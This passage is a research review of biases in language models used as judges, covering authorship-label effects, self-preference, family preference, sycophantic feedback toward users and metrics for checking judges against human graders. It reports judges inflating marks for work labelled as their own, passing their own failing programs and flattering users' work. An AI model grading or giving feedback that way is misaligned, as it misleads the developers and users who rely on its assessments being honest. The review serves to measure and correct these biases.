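The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But a judge would probably struggle to detect the difference between its own selections and those of other models.

The judges gave marks from 1 to 7 for four qualities:

- originality
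- dimensionality, meaning how far the elements depend on one another for their meaning
- coherence, meaning whether they fit into one story without contradictions
- tellability, meaning whether the story would have a point worth telling

The rubric described only marks 1 and 7.

In the first experiment, each judge marked every selection three times without any label, for a total of 9,000 gradings. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and severity and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between selections, the remaining judges showed no general preference for their own selections. These blind marks were the baseline for the second experiment.

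For the second experiment, the researchers used the blind marks to build 40 pairs for each judge. A pair had one own selection and one foreign selection whose average marks from that judge were within 0.25 of each other, with no quality more than 1 point apart. The judge then marked each selection on its own, under two labels. One version of the prompt called it "your own selection" and the other attributed it to "another language model", so half of the labels were false. With three repeats, this gave 4,800 gradings and the following averages:

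| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |

The false labels affected the mark as much as the true ones. In the code tests, by contrast, the patch's actual author mattered a lot.

The label effect was 0.57 for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. It appeared for originality even though the judges had, if anything, marked their own selections slightly harshly on that quality when they had no labels.

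### Do judges favour themselves or penalise others?

A gap of 0.43 between two labels doesn't show which label is responsible. A judge could be raising the marks of what it takes for its own work, lowering those of other models' work, or both. The blind marks separate the two:

inflation = average mark with the "own" label − average blind mark

deflation = average blind mark − average mark with the "other" label

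The two add up to the label effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, went 0.30 above its blind marks with one label and 0.34 below them with the other, so its label effect was 0.64. These are the changes for all ten judges:

| Judge | "Own" label against blind | "Other" label against blind | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
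| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges raised marks for responses labelled as their own and lowered them for responses labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised marks, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Averaged over the ten judges, the increase was 0.15 and the decrease was 0.28, so about two thirds of the label effect comes from lower marks for responses attributed to other models. A caller who truthfully writes "another AI produced this" may therefore get a stricter mark than one who doesn't name the author.

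The split is less certain than the total because the labelled prompts also told the judge that whoever made the selection had chosen the sentences as the most useful for a fictional narrative, and the blind prompt did not. That remark could have moved the marks under both labels, which might be why Llama 4 Maverick gave lower marks with either label than it did blind. Its effect cancels out when we compare the two labels, but not when we compare either one with the blind marks.

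### The same test on research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, which people are more likely to need graded than lists of story elements. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges marked them from 1 to 10 using a review form that described the marks. The researchers then paired 85 of the judges' own proposals with other models' proposals that were of similar quality when marked blind, and added the two labels.

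The overall mark was 0.20 points higher with the "own" label. Who had really written the proposal again made no measurable difference. When told that a proposal was their own, the judges marked it 0.24 points higher for novelty and 0.21 higher for excitement, but 0.12 lower for feasibility. The effect on expected effectiveness was too small to distinguish from zero.

The label doesn't raise every mark, and Chae and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps a judge that finds a project more novel and exciting also expects it to be harder to carry out.

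### An author's name in the filename

In Popov's experiment, the only sign of authorship was a name in the filename. Popov, an economist, used four documents of his own: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an exam question and an excerpt from a popular book. He gave each one six filenames. One was "Document", and the others added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each of three judges marked every combination 152 times for quality of writing, from 0 to 10, without a rubric, which produced the 10,944 marks whose narrow range was mentioned earlier.

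Popov reports the results as differences between groups of labels. From these one can work out how much each kind of name moved the average mark, compared with the plain filename:

| Judge | Own family's name | Rival models' names | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

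All three judges gave higher marks to a document with a person's name than to one with no name. An AI model's name raised Claude's marks, lowered Gemini's and barely affected GPT's. Only Gemini favoured its own family, giving slightly higher marks to documents with its family's name than to those with a rival's, while Claude and GPT gave slightly lower ones. Popov also tested whether an Asian name lowered the mark, and documents with the name "Chen" scored at most 0.05 points lower than those with "Sergey".

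The effects on single documents were much larger than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked the exam answer 0.75 points higher under the name "Claude" than under a rival's name, but it marked the book excerpt 0.56 points lower, the chess overview 0.49 lower and the assignment 0.09 lower. These four differences average −0.10. The largest gap between two filenames for the same document was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude, all on the book excerpt. Claude's gap is almost half the difference between its average marks for the best and worst documents.

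#### Ninety more texts

The first four documents were all by one person and might have been unusual, so Popov ran a second study. He had the three model families write a text for each of 30 briefs, including an essay on coffee and a report on sleep deprivation, and added two filenames to the original six. He collected twelve marks for each combination, for a total of 25,920.

The three judges now agreed more, and all gave texts with an AI model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points less than those with a person's name. When the judges graded texts from their own model family, naming that family rather than a rival raised the marks Gemini gave by 0.16 points, but raised those from GPT and Claude by only 0.02, and Claude's increase could easily be chance.

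Popov also estimated how much of the label effect is the same for every text. One can write the effect of label *l* on text *d* as

effect(*l*, *d*) = *a*(*l*) + *c*(*l*, *d*)

where *a* is the persistent part, which belongs to the label, and *c* is the part specific to that text. The persistent share is the variance of *a* divided by the variance of *a* and *c* together. In the first study, Claude's persistent part had a standard deviation of 0.11 and its text-specific part one of 0.22. That gives 0.11² ÷ (0.11² + 0.22²), or about a fifth. In the second study, the share was 18% for Claude, 64% for GPT and 63% for Gemini.

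A researcher who knows the persistent part can subtract it from a judge's marks. The text-specific part is harder to remove, because predicting it requires grading the same text with and without the label. This part makes up more than four fifths of the variance for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

#### How the document reaches the judge

OpenRouter, the service Popov used to send requests to the models, removes the names of uploaded files. He therefore put the filename and the document in the text of the prompt. To see whether this mattered, he had a Claude Opus model start separate sessions of Claude Sonnet and give them the exam answer, first as text and then as a file:

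| How the exam answer arrived | Plain filename | "From Claude" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, in a session started by Opus | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As a file, in a session started by Opus | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

The same label raised the mark, left it unchanged or lowered it, depending on the delivery. This was an informal check with one model and one document, and the sessions also differed in their tools and surrounding instructions. But even without an author's name, the average mark varied by two points, more than twice the largest label effect in the study.

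### Well-known names

A judge told that "Gemini" wrote a response, rather than "another language model", may react to Gemini's reputation as well as to the fact that the author is someone else. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used real model names. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with the names swapped in two different ways. The judges picked the best post for each title and marked every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

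When the posts had no names on them, Gemini chose its own as the best 45% of the time. This fell to 11% when its posts carried its own name and rose to 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% with its own name on them and 18% with Gemini's. Claude's name therefore made a post more likely to be chosen and Gemini's made it less likely, even when Gemini was the judge. Saraf and colleagues write that judges favoured what they believed to be their own work, but the names' reputations better explain Gemini's votes.

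The marks moved much less than the votes, by at most 12 points out of 100 compared with swings of up to 50. Scalar grading is less exposed to two problems that affect votes. The first is that a vote can change completely when a mark hardly changes. If one post deserves 8.1 and another 8.0, a label worth 0.2 points makes the second one win every time. The second is that swapping the names changes all three labels at once, so a post can gain votes because a competitor has received an unpopular name.

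The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Saraf and colleagues don't say how often they repeated each comparison, and ten titles per model is a small sample. Popov's newer judges didn't share the preference for Claude's name. Gemini 4 Argon gave documents with a rival's name lower marks than those with a plain filename.

### People, models and nationalities

The largest such experiment covers opinions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics such as vaccination mandates, media freedom and Taiwan. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how much they agreed with the statements, from 0 to 1. Each request either gave no source or named one of nine, including "a person", "a person from China", an unspecified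 language model and each of the four models.

Whether the supposed author was a person or a model made very little difference. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model lowered average agreement by 0.9 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Telling a model that it had written the statement itself lowered agreement in three of the four, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. But average agreement without a source was already above 90%, so a favourable label could not raise it much.

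Nationality mattered more. With "a person from China" as the source, agreement fell for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek scored one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation it gave for the 0 was that the statement departed from the One-China principle, which a Chinese person would be expected to support. Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of public healthcare similarly fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was "a person from the USA".

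Germani and Spitale doubt that this is hostility towards a nationality and suggest that the models evaluate a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to have. If so, the label leads the models to judge whether such a person would say it instead of whether it is right. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

These ratings measure agreement, not quality, so they don't carry over directly to marks for an assistant's response. Popov asked about the quality of writing, which leaves less room for an author's expected opinions to affect the rating, and found almost no average difference between Chen and Sergey. But a label could still change the question a judge answers in ordinary grading. A judge told that a ten-year-old wrote an essay might well mark it by the standards for a ten-year-old.

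### When the user seems to be the author

A judge may also believe that the person asking for the mark wrote the text. Chat models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how sycophancy affects feedback from five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on solutions to mathematics problems, arguments and poems, then asked again with an added sentence in which the user claimed to have written the text, denied having written it, or said that they really liked or disliked it.

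GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and chose the more positive one. If the added sentence made no difference, the new comment should win about half the time. It won more often when the user said they wrote or liked the text, and less often when the user said they disliked it. Claude 2 called an explanation of why the Sun looks white from space "a strong scientific argument" when the user liked it, but described it as resting on "a flawed premise" when the user disliked it.

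This measures how often the feedback improved, not by how much. A slightly warmer opening sentence counts the same as a complete change of verdict, so we can't convert the result into marks. The assistants are also several generations old.

Syco-bench, a newer public benchmark, tests how much more a model favours an idea when it comes from the user than when it comes from somebody else. Models differ substantially on this test, and their results correlate only weakly with those on the benchmark's other three tests, one of which measures whether a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend. A developer therefore can't infer that a model that resists siding with the user in arguments will also judge the user's own work fairly.

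Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, object that many earlier tests used leading or manipulative language. In their version, the user has a bet with another person, so a model that flatters the user disadvantages the other person. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how the wording of the user's message affects GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user put a claim as a question, but their sycophancy score was 24 percentage points higher when the user asserted the same claim. That test was about beliefs, not grading, but it suggests that "Is this answer correct?" is a safer request than "I think this answer is correct. Please grade it."

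None of these tests measured how many points out of ten a user gains by claiming authorship. The question matters most for direct grading, where a judge may mistake a quoted response for the user's work.

### Why the code study found so little

As the code tests showed, each judge's average marks for insecure patches usually stayed within 0.5 points whatever Khullar and colleagues told it about the author. That seems to conflict with a label effect that Chae and colleagues found in all ten judges. To compare the two, we need a common scale:

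share of the range = change in the mark ÷ (highest mark − lowest mark)

On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a label effect of 0.42 is 7% of it. Half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. The other results fit in as follows:

| Comparison | Change in the mark | Scale | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story selections, "own" against "other" label (Chae and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1 to 7 | 7% |
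| Research proposals, overall mark, same labels (Chae and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Insecure patches, different stated authors (Khullar and colleagues) | usually up to 0.5 | 0 to 10 | up to 5% |
| Filenames, average effect of a name (Popov) | up to 0.28 | 0 to 10 | up to 3% |
| Filenames, largest gap on one document (Popov) | 0.85 | 0 to 10 | 8.5% |
| Blog posts, largest shift in a quality mark (Saraf and colleagues) | 1.2 | 0 to 10 | 12% |
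| Opinions, language model against no source (Germani and Spitale) | under 0.01 | 0 to 1 | under 1% |
| Opinions, "a person from China", DeepSeek (Germani and Spitale) | 0.06 | 0 to 1 | 6% |

Most of the conflict between these results is only apparent. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of labels weak compared with that of the judge's own turn. Their 0.5 points is a rough upper limit and doesn't mean that labels had no effect. An effect the size of the one on research proposals would be well within that limit, and the one on story selections is only slightly larger. Khullar and colleagues also compared averages over many patches, and Popov's results show that an average can barely change while the marks of individual texts move a lot in both directions.

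These shares can understate an effect because judges use only part of the scale. In the story experiment, the label effect on dimensionality was 0.57, about a third of the standard deviation of the marks for that quality (about 1.6). That is enough to change the order of many selections with similar marks.

### What makes a label effect larger

An authorship label probably affects the mark less when the rubric ties the mark to something the judge can check. In the story experiment, the label affected coherence, where a judge can look for contradictions, half as much as dimensionality, which is much vaguer. Saraf and colleagues found that names changed the marks for informativeness most and hardly affected those for conciseness. The patches in Khullar and colleagues' study contained real security holes, which a judge could find regardless of who wrote the patches.

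But the rubric can't be the whole explanation, because Popov's request had no rubric and its average effects were smaller than those in the story experiment, where the rubric described both ends of the scale. A direct test would keep the text and the label fixed and vary only how precisely the rubric defines each mark. In a pilot close to this test, Guey and Bougault told two models that a draft was either their own or another AI's, and asked whether to accept edits that a program had already verified. The result was inconclusive, partly because about half of the rejections were for edits that repeated one another.

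The wording of the label may matter as much. Chae and colleagues stated plainly at the start of their prompt who wrote the response, while Popov hid a name in a filename. "From Claude" could mean that a person called Claude sent the file, and a judge may not connect the name with itself. This could be why Chae and colleagues' judges all favoured work labelled as their own, while Popov's mostly didn't.

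The evidence is less clear on whether a judge has to recognise the text for a label to affect the mark. The story selections gave the judge almost nothing to recognise, and true and false labels had the same effect. In Popov's studies, Gemini gave texts from its own family 0.16 points more when they were labelled "Gemini" than when they carried a rival's name, but the difference was only 0.05 for Popov's texts. This could be because a label has more effect when the style seems to confirm it, but GPT and Claude showed no clear sign of this.

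If the word "your" in a follow-up such as "Now rate your answer" had the same effect as labelling a response "your own" rather than "another language model", it would change the mark by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, based on the research proposals, or about 0.6, based on the story selections. That word could then account for part of a one-point difference between the two formats.

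## Is this the same as a judge preferring its own writing?

No. Self-preference is a gap between the marks for two different texts that deserve the same mark, while the format shift is a gap between two marks for the same text. A judge can have either without the other. In this table, the marks are invented and the two responses are equally good:

| | Own response, quoted | Own response, in the judge's turn | Foreign response, quoted | Self-preference | Format shift |
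|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| Judge B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | +1 |

Judge A favours its own response wherever it appears. Judge B is lenient only towards its own response, and only when that response is placed in its own turn. It treats the two responses alike when the caller quotes them. Switching from history grading to direct grading would therefore correct Judge B's marks but not Judge A's.

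The two effects may still be related, since the format shift in the code tests also depended mostly on who had actually written the patch. But self-preference can occur when the text is in a user turn, which lacks the internal signal that marks a model's own turns, and nobody has named an author. With neither cue, the judge can only be reacting to the text itself.

### Recognition or familiarity?

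One explanation is that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model was then given pairs of summaries and chose the better one, and in a separate test chose the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Human readers chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%, but GPT-4 preferred its own summaries by a much wider margin.

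The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version of a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

As Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as judging length and counting vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. They take this as evidence for their explanation, but a third factor could also be changing both scores. That factor could be confidence, since the training made models choose more decisively and both scores are calculated from the probabilities of their choices. Models were also worse at recognising their own writing when shown a single text, as a judge is in scalar grading. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time,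 it hardly ever claimed to have written it, even when it had.

A second explanation needs no recognition. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, and that their own text is simply the most predictable. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens of a text. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

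perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4.

The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Most of the six judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the two answers was the judge's own. If predictability explains the preference, a judge would rate another model's answer as highly as its own when both were equally predictable to it.

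Wataoka and colleagues could not get perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference in their study. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other answer. That is a large gap, although some of the votes against GPT-4 may have been close calls or mistakes by the voters.

Predictability also explains only part of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of answers in different languages, found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Squared, this means perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

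Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked both explanations. Judges had to say whether a program would pass a given test, and the researchers calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.88 on programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 on those it did not. Among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48, but it should have been close to 1 if predictability fully explained the preference.

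This favours recognition as the explanation, but a quarter of the programs is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable in it. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because judging a program correct may make a judge more likely to identify it as its own.

### A better author deserves better marks

Suppose a judge prefers its own answers to a weaker model's in 90% of cases. If its answers are better in those cases, its preference is correct. Early studies often couldn't distinguish correct preferences from bias.

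Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract a trusted judgement of quality. Three models that were not under test (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) voted on each pair of answers, and their majority verdict served as the "gold" judgement. The DBG score, named after the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

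The correction can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, but the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 percentage points. Without the correction, Qwen would seem to slightly favor its own answers, because Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0% of cases.

Larger models had scores closer to zero. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.6 points, compared with 0.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the score was 41.7 with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 with 14 billion. Style also affected the scores. In one test, the 8B Llama's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when another model rewrote both authors' answers in the same "attractive" style.

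These scores have two weaknesses. The gold judges agreed with people on only 74 of 100 sampled pairs, and the score shrinks when one author is much better than the other. Chen and colleagues model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the quality gap, *b* is the bias and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ). A bias of 0.4 adds 9.9 points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 1.5 points when the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3). The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored just 0.6, but the gold judges preferred its answers in 92.4% of cases, which left little room for bias to raise the score.

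A bigger problem is that a bad judge can look biased. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If its answers should win only 8% of the time, it gets a DBG score of 42 points despite having no preference, which is almost exactly the score of the smallest Qwen model.

### Comparing wrong answers with wrong answers

A model that got a question wrong will often be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Its vote for its own wrong answer may therefore reflect poor judgement rather than bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by checking how often the model votes for other models' wrong answers to the same question.

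They started with questions on which the judge's answer was worse than that of a reference model. The judge compared its own answer with the reference answer and gave a probability that its own was better. It then did the same for another model's answer that had also lost to the reference. The measure of self-preference is the difference:

extra vote = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

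On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% and other models' wrong answers 42.1%, a difference of 23.3 percentage points. On open-ended questions, the smallest Qwen model gave its own losing answers 49.8% and other models' 50.0%, so it seems to have been choosing at random.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues. They report that only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant over 37,448 queries.

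A finding here is the result for one judge on one dataset. It survives if the judge's average extra vote is above zero in a paired t-test at *p* < 0.05, meaning that an average this high would be unlikely if the judge treated its own losing answers like anyone else's. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, 28 survive. The 51% is therefore a share of these combinations, not the share of queries on which judges were biased or the share of the measured bias that was real.

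Whether a result survived is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Llama 3.1 8B's result on a coding benchmark survived with an extra vote of only 1.0 point. Qwen2.5-7B's result on mathematics had an extra vote of 9.4 points but did not survive, because it rested on 29 questions (*p* = 0.051).

The researchers also report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. But they started from the average probability a judge gave to its own losing answers, which would be 50% even for a judge that tossed a coin. Much of what the comparison removes is therefore ordinary error that a better starting measure would not have counted as bias.

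The test can also miss real self-preference. The other model's answer only has to lose to the same reference, so it may still be better than the judge's. On news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries about 18 to 23 points less than other models' losing summaries, but those came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better. Across all the datasets, judges and the models that replaced them had similar win rates (a correlation of 0.85), so this is probably not a problem everywhere.

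The correction casts doubt on one earlier conclusion. Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, but Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more. The small models' high self-preference scores had mostly come from poor judgement. On mathematics, the extra vote was −1.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B, though the larger model got only 20 questions wrong.

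### Does self-preference survive in later studies?

No published reply seems to dispute this test directly. Two studies from April 2026 control for quality in other ways, and both still find self-preference.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked only at pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and scored 9.25 and 9.375. The researchers then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs and compared that with a baseline that excluded the judge's answers. More capable models often showed at least as much self-preference as weaker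 ones.

The matching is imprecise because the two markers' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 about half the time. In some of the "equal" pairs, one answer will have been better than the other, and a capable judge may have noticed the difference.

In the most striking example, from Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so the researchers also compared GPT-5 with other capable models, one at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program, depending on the other model. This comparison is close to the one Roytburg and colleagues recommend, with a much stronger judge.

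The exact ratios are less certain than the published intervals suggest, because the researchers calculated the intervals as if each test were independent. GPT-5's 337 failed tests came from a set of only 177 problems, and one misunderstood problem can cause many failures.

GPT-5 may also have repeated its own mistakes when grading, rather than favouring its own work. A judge that wrongly dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 will accept that date in its own answer and in anyone else's. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only answers from other sources that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. Three of eleven judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) still gave their own answers 8 to 13 points more, while the other eight did not score their own higher. So shared mistakes can't explain every case, but they may explain many.

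Self-preference also varies a lot between judges and tasks. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general severity would predict, measured against a majority vote of five judges. Two Llama 4 judges were harder on their own failures than on other models'. Chae and colleagues found no general preference for a judge's own story selections in the blind part of their experiment.

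In a test with simple instructions such as "no commas", Pombal and colleagues found significantly weaker self-preference in scalar grading, where judges score one response at a time, than when judges compared two responses. This is probably because a direct comparison makes it easier for the judge to tell which response is its own.

### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour models from its own family. GPT-5 marked failed programs as correct about 12 times as often when they came from GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, as when they came from unrelated models. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's programs and 6.0 for its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower ratios for each other's programs, 1.7 and 1.6 respectively.

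Family preference did not always carry over to other tasks. On the medical conversations, the smallest Gemma 3 judge gave its two larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8 points more than expected from its general severity, but GPT-5 gave GPT-OSS-120B 1.5 points less than expected. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out a judge's relatives hardly changed their results, which suggests that family preference was weak among the mostly older models they tested.

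Self-preference in the strict sense doesn't arise when an unrelated judge grades other assistants' responses, although the judge may still favour authors whose style is familiar to it.

If all the responses come from the same author, for instance under two versions of a system prompt, any preference for that author mostly cancels out. The risk is greatest in a ranking of several authors that includes the judge's own model or another from the same family. Suppose a model from the judge's family deserves an average of 7.0 and an unrelated assistant deserves 7.3. If the judge's preference adds 0.4 points to the related model's average, that model ranks first. Quoting every response in a fresh conversation and removing the authors' names won't prevent this, because the preference depends on the text itself.

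A judge avoids the most obvious conflict of interest when none of the ranked models belongs to its family. But Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's outputs.

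## How is a judge checked against human graders, and would the check reveal these biases?

Researchers check a judge by having people grade the same responses and comparing the two sets of marks. The comparison shows whether the judge is too strict or too generous overall, and whether it can tell good responses from bad ones. It often won't reveal self-attribution bias, label effects or self-preference, because a typical check uses one format and reports a single figure for all authors combined.

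A researcher draws a random sample of the responses the judge will grade. Several people grade each response using the judge's rubric, without knowing who wrote it or what grades the others gave. The researcher measures how much the human graders agree with one another, then compares the judge's grades with theirs.

To interpret the judge's result, we need to know how much people agree with each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority verdict, so even a person would not get a perfect score. A correlation of 0.7 could be good or poor, depending on how well a person would do.

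### Six measures and two judges

Suppose that people have settled on marks for five responses, and two judges grade the same five:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge A | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Judge B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The usual measures disagree about which judge is better:

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
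|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.09 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Judge A is more useful, even though Judge B does better on exact agreement, plain kappa and mean error. Judge A's marks are always one point too high, so subtracting 1 corrects them all. Judge B gives a 6 to responses that deserve 3, 5 and 6, and no adjustment to its marks can separate them. If the response that deserves a 3 is dangerous advice, a developer who accepts every response marked 6 or higher will accept it.

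**Exact agreement** is the share of responses that get the same mark from the judge and from people. A mark that is off by one point counts the same as one that is off by six. Some matches will also happen by chance, especially if the judge and the people both use only a few marks.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share we would expect if the judge gave out the same marks in a random order,

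κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

For Judge B, *p*ₒ is 0.6 and *p*ₑ is 0.2, so kappa is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa still counts near misses as complete misses, which is why Judge A's kappa is slightly below zero.

**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses. The most common version uses squared gaps:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

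Judge B's average squared gap is 2 and the chance value is 6.8, so its weighted kappa is 0.71. Weighted kappa combines severity and poor ranking in one number, so we can't tell from a value of 0.8 alone which of the two problems a judge has.

**Correlation** (usually Pearson's) measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line. It is 1 for Judge A despite the extra point, and it would still be 1 for a judge that squeezed the whole scale between 6 and 7. Spearman's version, which uses ranks instead of marks, doesn't detect these differences either.

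**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in the marks comes from real differences between responses. The version for absolute agreement, which Li and colleagues used in the scale study, also lowers the score when one grader is stricter than another. For *n* responses and *k* graders,

ICC = (*M*ᵢ − *M*ₑ) ÷ (*M*ᵢ + (*k* − 1)*M*ₑ + (*k* ÷ *n*)(*M*ᵣ − *M*ₑ))

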